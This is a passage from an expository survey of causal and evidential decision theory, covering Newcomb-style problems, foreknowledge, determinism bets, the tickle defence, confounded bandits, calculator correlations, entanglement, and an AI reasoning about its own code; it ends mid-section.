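Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* keeps the orthodox order, in which the agent first conditions on everything she knows and then asks what each act would bring about. In one example, the agent and her sister each have a Christmas present. One present contains a toy and the other coal, and an oracle says that the agent will put a decorative sticker on the one with the toy. If getting the toy is worth 1 to her, Hitchcock's formula gives 1 for putting the sticker on her own present and 0 for putting it on her sister's. Gallow thinks the two acts are equally good, since the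 sticker doesn't move the toy. If she paid $90 to put the sticker on her own present, a friend who could see inside both presents would think she was wasting her money.

The orthodox order needs a careful account of what "would" happen. Suppose an agent can pay $50 for a bet that returns $150 if a fair coin lands heads, but she knows an oracle has already foreseen tails. If we suppose that she bets and give the coin a fresh 50% chance of heads, the bet is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25, and CDT recommends a bet she knows she will lose. Gallow therefore requires us to hold fixed any fact causally independent of the choice when we suppose a different act. The coin then still lands tails, so the bet is worth −$50. This condition doesn't settle what to suppose about the smoker's lungs, because smoking affects them.

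The three methods give different results for the fallen door. For the last row, suppose that before looking into the crystal ball, the agent thought there was a 1% chance she would kick the door.

| Method | Probability of burglary if she kicks | If she does not | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchcock: set the act, then condition on the door | 0.1% | 100% | Kick |
| Stern: set both the act and the door | 0.1% | 0.1% | Don't kick |
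| Gallow: condition on the door, then suppose the act | 9% | 9% | Don't kick |

The 9% will not last on Gallow's method. As the agent becomes sure that she won't kick the door, she must conclude that the burglar will break it, and the probability of burglary climbs towards 100%. The advice is still not to kick, because at every stage a kick would cost $20 and prevent nothing. An evidential theorist will point out that, among people who see the fallen door, nearly all who kick it escape the burglar and all who leave it alone are burgled. This is Newcomb's problem again, and Gallow concludes that foreknowledge gives causal theorists no new problem.

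Gallow also applied Stern's procedure to agents who are certain that their own choice will make their evidence come true. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern replies that such agents have no genuine choice, so it doesn't matter what they do. Chance Indifference would explain why. Seeing the fallen door makes the agent more likely to kick it, so her options no longer have equal chances.

Ordinary decisions can have the same structure as the crystal ball cases. Stern imagines a patient whose lungs are already black and who consults a published statistical model. The model includes black lungs only as an effect of smoking, so she has to enter a present fact as though it resulted from her choice. If a gene in the model both blackens lungs and protects against cancer, conditioning on black lungs makes not smoking look like evidence of the protective gene. Setting the variable to "black" instead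 avoids the error, and in this case she does know that her coming choice did not blacken her lungs.

### Robots and muscle twitches

Schwarz has two further objections to Meek and Glymour that apply even without exotic evidence. The first is that there may be no interventions to condition on. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's predisposition could fully determine what she does, and the predictor could be fallible because it has an imperfect view of her. Her decision would then have no outside cause, so the graph would not contain an intervention variable I. The same is presumably true of a robot that runs a fixed program. But robots face decisions, and many people study decision theory in order to build them.

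The second objection is that an intervention may not be a decision. Suppose random electrical fluctuations in the agent's muscles sometimes make her take one box. They come from outside the graph and break the link between predisposition and act, so they meet the technical definition of an intervention, but they have nothing to do with what she wants or believes. Conditioning on them would tell her what to expect if her arm twitched, which isn't what she is trying to decide.

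Pearl's do-operator avoids both objections in their original form. It deletes the factor for the act without needing a real event to play the role of I, and it applies equally well to a robot and a person. But an agent who uses it is no longer conditioning on something that might happen. The two camps therefore use different formulas again, and the agent needs another reason to ignore the evidence her act provides about its causes.

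Schwarz suggested doing without interventions. In Newcomb's problem, the agent could average over two causal hypotheses, one on which the opaque box is certainly empty and one on which it certainly holds $1 million. On each hypothesis, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, even if she conditions on the act instead of intervening on it. This is close to the original theories of Lewis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms, with causal graphs in place of their hypotheses.

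Schwarz changed his mind after a conversation with Stern. *IDT again* explains that the two hypotheses don't fit the usual rules for causal graphs. If the box is certain to be empty, its contents don't vary with the prediction, so the arrow from the prediction to the contents represents no dependence. Most users of causal graphs accept a Minimality Condition, which forbids such arrows. If the contents do vary with the prediction, the agent's choice becomes evidence about them again, unless she adopts very unusual conditional probabilities.

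With standard graphs, she therefore seems to need a single hypothesis on which the prediction is still uncertain. For that hypothesis to support two-boxing, she has to treat her decision as an outside cause, and she should be confident that the predictor foresaw whatever she decides. Schwarz became more doubtful about using causal models in decision theory at all, because every version he considered seemed to recommend acting on mere correlations in some cases.

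### When the past and the laws fix the act

The do-operator can set an act even when the act has sufficient causes. But if determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature together allow only one act, so an agent who uses the operator to suppose that she does something else has to suppose that the past or the laws were different.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed has turned this into a series of bets, which Kment discusses in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*. In one, an agent who is certain that determinism is true chooses whether to raise her arm. Her payoff depends on whether yesterday's state of the universe, together with the actual laws, rules out her raising it.

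| | Past and laws rule out raising it | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| She raises her arm | $10 | −$1 |
| She keeps it down | $1 | −$10 |

She can't affect the past or the laws, so CDT in its usual form gives each column the same probability under both acts. Raising her arm is then $9 better in each column. But she will never win or lose $10. If she raises her arm, the past and the laws did not rule out raising it, and she loses $1. If she keeps it down, they did rule out raising it, and she wins $1. Ahmed and Kment both conclude that she should keep it down.

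The problem with the physical graph arises when we cut the arrow between the past and the act. The cut leaves the probabilities of the columns unchanged and pairs each column with both acts, even where the pair is logically impossible. Kenton and colleagues' rule for choosing variables, that no value of one should exclude a value of another, would forbid this graph. Following the rule protects the method but leaves the agent without advice about a bet she fully understands.

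A causal theorist might instead blame the account of what would have happened. On Lewis's account, if the agent had acted differently, the past would have been the same until shortly before the act, when a small "miracle" would have broken the actual laws. This leads to trouble if she is confident that a certain deterministic principle is a law and gets a reward for saying something true. If she asserts the principle and is right, her denial would also have been true, because it would have needed a miracle that made the principle false. CDT therefore rates denying the principle at least as highly as asserting it, even though she is confident that it is true.

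Other philosophers keep the laws fixed and let the whole past differ slightly. This approach gives the right answers to both bets, but it fails on Kment's revised version of the arm bet. The new bet is on whether the laws and the actual state of the universe yesterday together rule out raising the arm. Supposing a different past doesn't affect that proposition, because it is about the actual past. The laws are fixed too, so the columns again stay the same for both acts, and CDT again implies that she should raise her arm.

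Gallow's account has a related difficulty. Gallow supposes that the agent's choice doesn't depend on its causal past, then works out what would follow while holding every causally independent fact fixed. In a deterministic world, those facts include the past and the laws, and no possible world combines all of them with an act that the agent doesn't actually perform. The account therefore can't hold every causally independent fact fixed when it evaluates such an act.

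Kment also holds the unaffected facts fixed, but asks the agent to evaluate each act assuming that the act is compatible with them. If she supposes that she raises her arm, she must also suppose that the past and the laws allowed it, so raising it is worth −$1. Keeping it down is worth $1, because she must then suppose that the past and the laws ruled out raising it.

The result is a weighted average of the two decision theories. The agent should use EDT on the assumption that facts beyond her influence determine her act, and CDT on the assumption that they don't, with weights that depend on how likely she thinks each assumption is. This resembles the average that Stern rejected for Moriah, but it depends on whether facts beyond the agent's influence determine the act, not on whether the act has causes in the graph. A predisposition that only inclined the agent towards one box would therefore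 not be enough to justify using EDT.

Kment's theory therefore matches orthodox CDT in some versions of Newcomb's problem but not others. It implies that an agent should take one box if she is certain that the past and the laws determine her choice, and both if she is certain that they leave it open. Since the evidential calculation favours one box by $979,000 and the causal one favours two by $1,000, even a modest credence in determinism can make the average favour one box.

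A causal theorist who accepts this has to give up the dominance argument in its general form, and Kment argues that there are independent reasons to restrict it. She also has to accept that two people can face the same boxes, trust the same 99% record and draw the same causal arrows, yet ought to choose differently because they disagree about determinism.

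## Using the agent's own inclination as evidence

An agent often knows something about the causes of her act before she performs it. Cheryl can't feel her potassium deficiency, but she may well notice that she wants a banana. If her graph has a node for her inclination, and she can observe it, she can use it as evidence before she chooses. Some evidential theorists have argued on this basis that EDT gives sensible advice in cases like hers. Researchers in causal inference have used the same idea to show that an agent who intervenes without considering her inclination can lose money.

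### Chewing gum and the gene

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) describes a case in which people who chew gum are much more likely than others to die of a throat abscess before age 50. Researchers first suspect that gum damages the throat. A second study finds that most chewers have a gene called CGTA and reports death rates separately for people with and without it.

| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
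|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Lacks the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

Chewing lowers the death rate in both rows because it helps kill the bacteria that form abscesses. Chewers die more often only because the gene makes people want gum and also makes them prone to abscesses.

Suppose half of all people have the gene, and 90% of carriers chew gum but only 10% of non-carriers do. Then 90% of people who chew gum are carriers, compared with 10% of people who don't.

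Death rate of chewers: 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 8% = 81%

Death rate of abstainers: 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 11% = 20%

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. (In Yudkowsky's story, the first study reports rates of 90% and 10%, which is slightly too far apart. No mixture of the two rows can put chewers above 89% or abstainers below 11%.)

A causal agent leaves her probability of having the gene at 50% whatever she does. Her risk of death is then 48.5% if she chews and 55% if she doesn't, so she chews. An evidential agent who knows only the statistics compares the 81% death rate among chewers with the 20% rate among abstainers. She abstains, giving up some protection to avoid bad news about her genes.

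Nozick's original paper on Newcomb's problem contained a case of this kind. In Gibbard and Harper's version, King Solomon considers sending for another man's wife. Kings who lack charisma do this more often, and their lack of charisma also makes a revolt more likely. Philosophers now usually discuss a version called the smoking lesion, in which smoking is harmless and an inherited condition causes both smoking and cancer. Yudkowsky prefers a version about chewing gum because smoking actually causes cancer, and readers find it hard to set that aside.

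### The tickle defence

The philosopher Ellery Eells defended EDT in 1984 by arguing that the agent can notice her desire for gum before she decides whether to chew it. Philosophers call the desire a "tickle", and the argument is known as the tickle defence. It adds a node to the graph:

gene → desire → chewing

gene → abscess ← chewing

The agent's desire for gum screens off chewing from the gene. Once she knows that she wants gum, choosing to chew it gives her no further evidence about the gene, and chewing can only improve her chances.

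Suppose 90% of carriers and 10% of other people feel the desire, and almost everyone does what they feel like doing. An agent who wants gum then has a 90% chance of carrying the gene, whether or not she chews it. If she doesn't want gum, the chance is 10%.

| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Wants gum | 81% die | 90% die |
| Doesn't want gum | 16% die | 20% die |

The raw statistics mostly reflect the difference between the top left cell and the bottom right one, because nearly everyone is in one of those two. An agent who knows what she wants compares two cells in the same row, and chewing is better in each row.

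EDT and CDT now agree on the probabilities as well as the advice, since P(death | chew, desire) = P(death | do(chew), desire). The desire is also easier to handle than evidence from a crystal ball, because it comes before the act and the act doesn't affect it. The agent can therefore condition on it before or after she intervenes.

The defence needs two further assumptions. The first is that the gene influences chewing only through the desire. If it also weakened people's self-control in a way they couldn't detect, those who chewed gum would still be more likely to carry the gene than others who wanted it equally. The second is that some people act against their desires. If everyone who wanted gum chewed it, nobody would want gum and abstain, so the probability of dying given that one does both would be undefined.

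### Agents who cannot feel the desire

Some agents are bad at introspection, and some influences on a choice may be impossible to feel. As Yudkowsky recounts, Eells extended the argument to these agents with the "metatickle" defence. The agent makes a tentative decision, treats it as evidence about herself, and reconsiders. If she changes her mind, she treats the new decision as further evidence and reconsiders again, until her decision no longer changes.

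With the figures above, an agent might first decide to abstain and conclude from this that she probably lacks the gene. If the final act would give her no further evidence about the gene, her risk is now 16% with chewing and 20% without, so she switches to chewing. She then concludes that she probably has the gene, but her risk is now 81% with chewing and 90% without, so she sticks with chewing.

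Yudkowsky objects that the method is complicated. The agent has to assign probabilities to her own decisions and sometimes revise them sharply, and nothing guarantees that the process will end.

Eells also concluded that an evidential agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor detects which way people are leaning with 99% accuracy. An agent who notices her own leaning can then work out the probability that the million is in the box, and her final choice no longer affects that probability.

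| | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Leaning towards one box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Leaning towards both | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more in each row, as in the causal calculation. Yudkowsky notes that most decision theorists at the time thought two-boxing was rational, so they counted this result in the defence's favour. Someone who wants to chew the gum but take only one box has to explain why she accepts the defence for gum and not for boxes. Yudkowsky begins to explain the difference by pointing out that even a causal agent would gladly commit to one-boxing before the predictor examined her, but would have no reason to commit in advance to avoiding gum.

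The argument for two boxes depends on what the predictor can detect. If it can foresee an agent's whole deliberation, including a last-minute change of mind, then her leaning doesn't screen off her choice from the prediction. An agent who leans towards one box and then talks herself into taking both should, in that case, expect to find the opaque box empty. The predictor's 99% accuracy is measured against what people actually chose, so if many people had leaned one way and chosen the other, a predictor that could detect only leanings would have done much worse. Either few people switch, then, or the predictor foresees it when they do.

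### A casino that exploits inclinations

In the gum case, knowing her own inclination changes an evidential agent's choice but not a causal agent's. In other cases, it can change both. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, imagine a casino with two slot machines, M1 and M2. (In machine learning, a "bandit" problem is one where an agent must learn by trial which of several options gives the highest reward.) Half of the gamblers are drunk, and a machine's lights are blinking half the time, independently of who is playing. Both factors influence which machine the gamblers choose, though the gamblers don't realise it. The casino has studied these habits, and its machines can detect whether a player is drunk, so it sets the chances of winning as follows.

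| Gambler | Lights | Inclined to play | Chance of winning on M1 | Chance of winning on M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | M1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | M2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk | Off | M2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk | Blinking | M1 | 20% | 40% |

The four rows are equally likely. The law requires the machines to pay out at least 30% of the time, so inspectors recruit gamblers and send each to a random machine. They find that M1 pays out 30% of the time (the average of 10%, 50%, 40% and 20%), and so does M2, so the casino passes. Yet people who play the machine they feel like playing win only 15% of the time (the average of 10% and 20%), whichever machine that is. Somebody who always played the other machine would win 45% of the time (the average of 50% and 40%).

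Neither the inspectors' results nor the records of ordinary gamblers favour one machine over the other. A gambler who compares P(win | do(M1)) with P(win | do(M2)) gets 30% for both and may as well toss a coin. To do better, she needs the expected payoff of playing x given that she is inclined to play x′:

E[Yₓ | X = x′]

Here X is the machine she would naturally choose, and Yₓ is what she would win if she played x. For a gambler inclined towards M1, the value is 0.15 for M1 and 0.45 for M2. Bareinboim and colleagues propose that she choose the x with the highest value, a rule they call the regret decision criterion.

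Their second example has a different payout table, in which the two kinds of data favour different machines.

| | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gamblers who chose the machine themselves | 40% | 15% |
| Gamblers sent there at random | 35% | 37.5% |
| If inclined towards M1 | 40% | 60% |
| If inclined towards M2 | 30% | 15% |

The gamblers' own records support playing M1, while the randomised experiment supports playing M2. Each machine is the better choice for only half of the gamblers. A gambler who always plays the machine she isn't inclined towards wins 45% of the time, which is more often than if she always played M1 or always played M2.

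Bareinboim and colleagues also simulated the first casino, with 1,000 plays in each run. A standard learning algorithm that ignored the player's inclination finished about 150 wins short of a perfect player, which is the difference between winning 30% and 45% of the time. A version that kept track of the inclination finished about 11 wins short. A third version, which also started with records of how often ordinary gamblers won when they followed their inclinations, finished about 1 win short.

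These results don't show that intervening is a mistake. The graph just needs separate nodes for the inclination and the act:

inclination ← drink and lights → payout

inclination → act → payout

Setting the act cuts the arrow from the inclination to the act, but the agent can still observe her inclination, which is evidence about the drink and the lights. CDT lets her update on what she has observed before she compares her options. She loses money only if she uses an average over all gamblers even though she knows which kind she is. An evidential agent who knows her inclination gets the same 45%, because her inclination screens off her act from the drink and the lights.

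### Measuring the payoff of the other choice

In a casino with two machines, a gambler could work out the 45% without ever playing against her inclination. The inspectors' figure for M2 is an average over people inclined towards M2, who win 15% of the time there, and people inclined towards M1, whose chance is unknown:

0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × E[Y_M2 | X = M1]

The unknown term must be 0.45. With three machines, each equation has two unknowns, so the two kinds of data are no longer enough to solve it. Bareinboim and colleagues suggest stopping each player just before she pulls the lever, noting which machine she was about to play, and then assigning her one at random. Unlike an ordinary randomised trial, this records what each player would have chosen.

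*Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) objects that this is often impossible or unethical in medicine, where it would mean overruling a patient's or doctor's decision. The paper instead uses whether patients took their assigned treatment, which also partly reveals the hidden differences between them.

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) prove in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* that the best rule that takes the inclination into account never does worse than the best rule that ignores it, because an agent can always choose the same act whatever her inclination. The two rules do equally well if nothing hidden influences both the inclination and the payoff. The result also covers sequences of decisions. In one example, a shop manager repeatedly decides whether to restock, and the expected reward in each period is 0.1 if a computer carries out the manager's intention and 0.9 if it does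 the opposite. The manager's intention is therefore useful information for the computer, even though the manager's own choices are bad.

An agent who applies the rule to herself has to decide what counts as her inclination. If she leans towards M1 and the rule selects M2, she might then regard M2 as her inclination, and the rule would select M1. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee accept that people change their minds while deliberating, and they count only the final choice before the interruption as the inclination. In the casino, this works if drink and the lights still determine that choice. A gambler who has already corrected for her bias and then applies the rule again will return to the worse machine.

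Many statisticians had thought that quantities such as E[Yₓ | X = x′] were impossible to measure directly, because nobody can both take a treatment and go without it. *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) identifies which of them an experiment can sample. The main constraint is that each process can happen only once to each individual. An experimenter can record which machine a gambler was about to play, then have her play another and see what she wins, but can't see what the same play would have won on both machines.

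Sometimes an experimenter can also change the value of a variable that one part of a system receives without changing it for the rest. To test whether an automated speeding camera is biased against red cars, one can recolour a blue car in the video. The software then receives an image of a red car, but the car's speed and the behaviour of other drivers are still those recorded with a blue car. Raghavan and Bareinboim give an algorithm that takes a graph and a list of possible experimental actions and determines whether a given quantity can be sampled. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, use this work to decide which of these actions a learning agent should try. They require the agent's experimental abilities to be stated explicitly, because a quantity can be mathematically well defined and still be impossible to measure.

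Inclinations can also help find a missing common cause. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2026), in *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent*, analysed records from three intensive-care databases and found that mechanical ventilation seemed to raise the death rate of the patients who received it. They think the records almost certainly omit something that doctors noticed when they decided whom to ventilate. They propose showing a doctor two patients with similar records, only one of whom was ventilated, and asking why. The doctor might say that one of them was visibly struggling to breathe, which suggests a variable to add to the graph. So far they have tested the idea on partly simulated data, using clinical notes in place of the doctors' knowledge.

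In a Newcomb version of the casino experiment, the experimenter would stop people who were about to take one box and, by coin flip, make half of them take both. If the predictor had responded only to their inclinations, those who took both would average $991,000 and the others $990,000, so the regret decision criterion would recommend two-boxing, as Eells did. But a one-boxer could accept this result and still take one box. The predictor may have had no way to foresee the coin flip, but might well have foreseen that she would override her own inclination after thinking about the problem.

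## Testing whether physical causes account for every correlation

If a predictor foresees last-minute changes of mind, the agent's inclination can't fully explain the correlation between the prediction and the choice. A causal theorist can reply that her graph is missing another physical cause, such as the brain state behind the change of mind.

To test whether physical causes account for every correlation an agent expects, we can check each pair of correlated events in which neither affects the other. If learning whether one event occurred would change her expectations about the other, even after she had learned everything about the physical causes of both, her beliefs violate the causal Markov condition on the physical graph.

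### Envelopes and calculators

Yudkowsky starts with a pair that passes. Somebody rolls a die, seals a record of the result in each of two envelopes, and sends one to Mongolia and the other to Neptune. Anyone who finds a four in Mongolia knows that there is also a four on Neptune. A graph containing only the two envelopes gets this wrong. Each has a 1/6 chance of containing a four, so if no arrow connects them, the chance that both do is 1/36. The right answer is 1/6. Adding the roll as a common cause restores the Markov condition:

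Mongolia ← roll → Neptune

Someone who already knows the roll learns nothing about one envelope by opening the other.

Yudkowsky then considers two calculators that are about to compute 678 × 987. The agent hasn't done the multiplication, but she is sure that the answer is either 669186 or 669168 and thinks them equally likely. She inspects every circuit in both machines and confirms that they work. She now knows all the physical causes of the displays, but she still assigns a probability of 0.5 to each display showing 669186. The Markov condition requires the displays to be independent given those causes, so the probability that both show 669186 should be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

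| | Physical graph | Sensible belief |
|---|---|---|
| Both show 669186 | 25% | 50% |
| Both show 669168 | 25% | 50% |
| The displays differ | 50% | 0% |

Yudkowsky uses bets to show what the mistake costs. Suppose the agent uses the physical graph to price tickets that pay $1. She would sell a ticket on "both show 669186" and a ticket on "both show 669168" for 30 cents each, taking in 60 cents when she is certain to pay out $1. She would also pay 40 cents for a ticket on "the displays differ", which is worthless. The person trading with her needs to know only that both calculators work, not what the product is.

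A shared physical cause, such as a factory that made both machines, would not explain the correlation, because the factory can influence the displays only through the state of the machines, which she has already inspected. Selection can also produce a correlation, but nobody chose these two calculators because their answers matched. In Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, the calculators are on Mars and Venus and compute 123 × 456. Someone who sees 56,088 on Mars can conclude, before light could travel between the planets, that the calculator on Venus shows the same number.

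The unknown product behaves much like an unobserved common cause. Suppose three calculators show 56,088, 56,088 and 56,086. The displays are evidence about the true product. If the two answers were equally likely beforehand, and each calculator independently shows the wrong one 1% of the time, the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of 56,088. Yudkowsky therefore adds the product to the graph as a node with an arrow to each display. Functional decision theorists likewise treat decisions as outputs of computations.

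### An agent that has read its own code

*Towards a New Decision Theory* describes an AI that has access to its own source code, memories and sensory data, and still has to choose an output. Suppose that it faces Newcomb's problem and that the predictor has read the same code and data:

choice ← code and data → prediction

The AI knows everything about the common cause but hasn't finished deliberating, and it thinks it is equally likely to take one box or two. According to the Markov condition, its choice is independent of the prediction given what it knows, so the predictor has a 50% chance of being wrong. But the AI knows that the predictor is right 99% of the time, and nothing in the code suggests that this case is an exception, so it should put the chance of a wrong prediction at 1%.

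Yudkowsky makes a similar point about a man called Andy. The predictor copies Andy's exact state at 7 a.m. and runs the copy to find out what he will do. An observer who had inspected that state completely, but couldn't work out from it what Andy would choose, could still learn about his choice by watching the copy run.

An agent who can read her own code is the extreme case of the tickle defence, and her situation helps to explain why somebody might chew the gum but take only one box. A gene can influence her choice only through her state before she deliberates. If she knew that state completely, she would learn nothing more about the gene from chewing gum, even if she didn't yet know what she would choose. She could still learn about the prediction from her choice, because the predictor has worked out what her state leads to and she doesn't yet know that.

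In *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, Cavalcanti (2009) suggests that an AI with access to all the relevant parts of its algorithm would know in advance what the predictor had forecast. Its choice would then be no evidence about the prediction, so it could never face a Newcomb problem. This is plausible for a one-line program that always takes both boxes. But a program that deliberates can't in general discover its choice by running a copy of itself first, because that copy would begin by running another copy, and so on without end. The program can therefore know all of its code without knowing its choice, just as the agent with the calculators knew every circuit but not the product.

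The leftover correlation doesn't prove that the AI should take one box. A causal theorist can assign fixed probabilities to two hypotheses, that the code leads to one-boxing and that it leads to two-boxing. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more under each. But this comparison requires the theorist to suppose that the AI takes both boxes even though its code leads to one-boxing. Ahmed's bets on determinism show how impossible combinations like this can lead CDT to the wrong choice.

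Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, explains the correlation through physical causes. Neal argues that a predictor could be nearly perfect only by simulating the participant's thoughts. On a functionalist view, which holds that the right kind of processing is enough for consciousness, the simulation would be conscious too. The participant then can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice physically causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty.

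Suppose she thinks both possibilities equally likely and wants the real participant to have the money. Taking one box then has a 50% chance of causing a $1 million gain, while taking both has a 50% chance of adding $1,000, so CDT itself recommends taking one box. This argument doesn't cover a predictor that proves what the AI will do without running it, if such a predictor is possible. Neal also describes realistic predictors that are only fairly accurate because they rely on statistical patterns in people's choices. He thinks participants should take both boxes when facing these predictors.

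### Ignorance of what a computation will produce

A logically omniscient agent, one who knows every logical consequence of what she knows, would find no leftover correlation. After inspecting the calculators, she would be certain that each will show 669186, so her probability that both do would be 1 × 1 = 1, as the Markov condition requires. If the AI were logically omniscient, it would likewise know its choice before making it. The failure therefore seems to lie in the agent's beliefs, not in the physics.

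Pearl's justification of the Markov condition supports this. As *Quantum Causal Models* (2019) explains, Pearl derives the condition from determinism, on the assumption that each variable is a function of its parents and some further factor λᵢ, which may be unobserved:

Xᵢ = fᵢ(parents of Xᵢ, λᵢ)

The agent with the calculators knows the function and all its inputs, and the derivation assumes that she also knows its output.

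Ordinary probability theory also rules out uncertainty about logical facts, as *Logical Induction* (2016) notes. The paper distinguishes two ways to be uncertain about the output of a computer whose algorithm we know. We may lack an empirical fact, such as what signal is on the input wire, or we may know the input but not what the algorithm will do with it. In the second case, the missing fact is logical. So the agent who gives 669186 a probability of 0.5 has broken the rules of probability theory before she draws a graph.

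She can't avoid this entirely. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that there are too many logical implications for anything to hold them all, so any beliefs a computer can work out must leave some out. And an agent who already knew what she would decide would have nothing left to deliberate about. The Markov condition can therefore hold in the physical world but fail in the beliefs of an agent using the graph to decide.

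It isn't always clear which kind of uncertainty an agent has. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) notes that in a deterministic universe, all uncertainty could count as uncertainty about what the laws of physics imply. An agent might know exactly how a die left the thrower's hand but be unable to calculate how it will land. The envelopes would still pass the test, because the die comes to rest before anyone fills them, and its position is a physical cause of both records. The calculators share no such past event. Each works out the product separately, so ignorance of a calculation is a problem for the graph only when the same calculation matters in more than one place.

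*Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (2008) treats such matches differently, by measuring how much shorter the description of two objects becomes when they are described together. If two people write out the digits of π, their pages match perfectly, but a short rule generates either page, so the match is no evidence of a common past. This is a good reason not to look for a hidden physical link between the calculators, but it doesn't help the agent price her tickets, because she still has to expect the displays to match.

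### Entangled particles

Some correlations would remain even for an agent with unlimited computing power. Physicists can prepare pairs of entangled particles whose measurement results are correlated in ways that no ordinary common cause seems able to produce. Ahmed and Caulton (2014), in *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations*, use these correlations to argue against CDT. Their set-up has two devices, each with three settings, that display "yes" or "no" with equal probability. The devices always agree when they are on the same setting and agree 25% of the time when they are on different settings.

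The natural explanation, that both particles leave their source with the same instructions, fails if those instructions are independent of the settings. The instructions would give one answer for each setting. With three settings and only two possible answers, at least two settings must share an answer, so devices on different settings should agree at least a third of the time, averaged over the three pairs of settings. They agree only a quarter of the time. This argument is a version of a theorem that the physicist John Bell published in 1964. According to *Quantum interpretations, causality and quantum computation* (2024), such results force us to give up either the classical rules for causal models or the limits that relativity places on what can cause what.

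Now an agent chooses two different settings and bets on the result. She wins $2 if she bets on "same" and is right, and $1 if she bets on "different" and is right. At the quantum probabilities, "same" is worth 50 cents and "different" 75 cents. Ahmed and Caulton argue that a causal theorist who thinks there is no causal link between the devices has to treat their readings as independent. If the two devices are on the same setting and have chances x and y of showing "yes", the chance that they agree is then

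xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)

This equals 1 only if x and y are both 0 or both 1. The answers must therefore be fixed in advance, as if the particles carried instructions, and the agent should expect the answers to agree at least a third of the time when the settings differ. If agreement is equally likely for all three pairs of different settings, "same" is worth at least 67 cents to her and "different" at most 67 cents. If the prize for "same" were $2.10, she would definitely choose "same", which is the worse bet.

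Schwarz, in *Betting on collapse*, replies that these are the assumptions Bell refuted, and that CDT can use the chances given by quantum physics. Suppose both devices were on setting 3, and after the experiment, but before the agent sees the result, someone offers her a bet on "same". Buying the bet doesn't influence the displays, but that is no reason to think they have only a 50% chance of agreeing. Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper, in *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, add that a causal theorist should take account of every lawlike dependence in nature, causal or not. They also note that her choice of bet is no evidence about the readings, so this isn't a Newcomb problem.

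Ahmed and Caulton anticipated part of this reply by suggesting that the chances relevant to CDT could vary from one run to the next and need not match long-run frequencies. Koberinski and colleagues answer that if the settings are independent of this variation, the runs with any given pair of settings are a fair sample. The long-run frequencies would then still obey Bell's limit, but experiments show that they don't.

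The remaining possibility is that the settings and the instructions are correlated. Bell called one version of this superdeterminism. Koberinski and colleagues object that another theorem rules out the kind of instructions Ahmed and Caulton have in mind. That objection seems hasty, because a source that somehow matched its instructions to the settings in advance could supply whatever answers the statistics required.

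Cavalcanti built a game around this possibility. Alice and a distant partner each press a red or a green button on every box in a long row, and each box releases a marble marked +1 or −1. They multiply the numbers from each pair of matching boxes and average the products for each combination of colours. Writing ⟨rg⟩ for the average when Alice presses red and her partner green, the score is

F = ⟨rr⟩ + ⟨rg⟩ + ⟨gr⟩ − ⟨gg⟩

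If the numbers are independent of the buttons, the expected score is at most 2. With entangled particles, it can reach 2√2, or about 2.83. Alice can take a safe $1,000 or play for $1 million, which she wins if her score is above 2.8. If the boxes have in effect predicted her choices, she can't influence the numbers on the marbles. By Cavalcanti's causal calculation, she should then expect a score of 2 or less and take the $1,000, even though almost everyone who plays wins the million.

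Cavalcanti accepts that superdeterminism has very little credibility, but argues that any credence in it at all would let someone exploit a causal agent by adjusting the winning score. Adjusting the score isn't enough, because if Alice gives superdeterminism a 10% credence, she still expects a roughly 90% chance of winning, so playing is worth about $900,000 to her. To make her refuse, one would also have to change the prizes, for instance by offering her a safe $950,000. Ahmed and Caulton reject Cavalcanti's argument because it treats the partner's choices as if they were also Alice's to make. They defend a similar conclusion with their own bets, but concede that it doesn't apply on any many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics.

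The problem in each of these cases has a different source from the problem with the calculators. If superdeterminism is true, an earlier physical state accounts for both the buttons and the marbles. The physical graph then passes the test, and CDT and EDT disagree for the same reason as in the original Newcomb's problem. If there are no such hidden instructions, the graph fails, but the correlation it leaves unexplained is between two readings, not between the agent's choice and a prediction of that choice.

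Knowing more logic wouldn't account for the particles' correlation either. As *A Semantics for Counterfactuals in Quantum Causal Models* (2023) explains, even a complete description of how the entangled state came about doesn't in general make the two outcomes independent. Quantum causal models therefore replace the classical Markov condition with one that allows a shared quantum state to be a common cause. The calculators' correlation doesn't require this change, since an agent can account for it by multiplying 678 by 987.

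## Intervening on the decision process or the policy

To explain why two calculators agree, an agent has to mention the product they both compute, which is not a physical cause. A correct prediction is easier to explain physically, because the predictor examined something before filling the boxes, perhaps the agent's brain or her code, and a physical graph can include whatever it examined. If the agent sets that node instead of her act, one-boxing does better than two-boxing, as it did when she set her predisposition, and every arrow in the graph is still physical. Some philosophers have built decision theories on this idea. They have to explain how someone standing in front of the boxes can set something that the predictor has finished examining.

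### Three nodes to choose from

*Decision theory*, a 2009 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Pearl's method doesn't determine which node an agent should set when she considers what she could do. The post describes three kinds of agent, each with its own graph of Newcomb's problem.

An agent that sets its action needs only a small graph:

action → payoff ← prediction

It takes both boxes, as CDT recommends. An agent that sets its "innards", the physical circuitry between its senses and its actions, adds a node:

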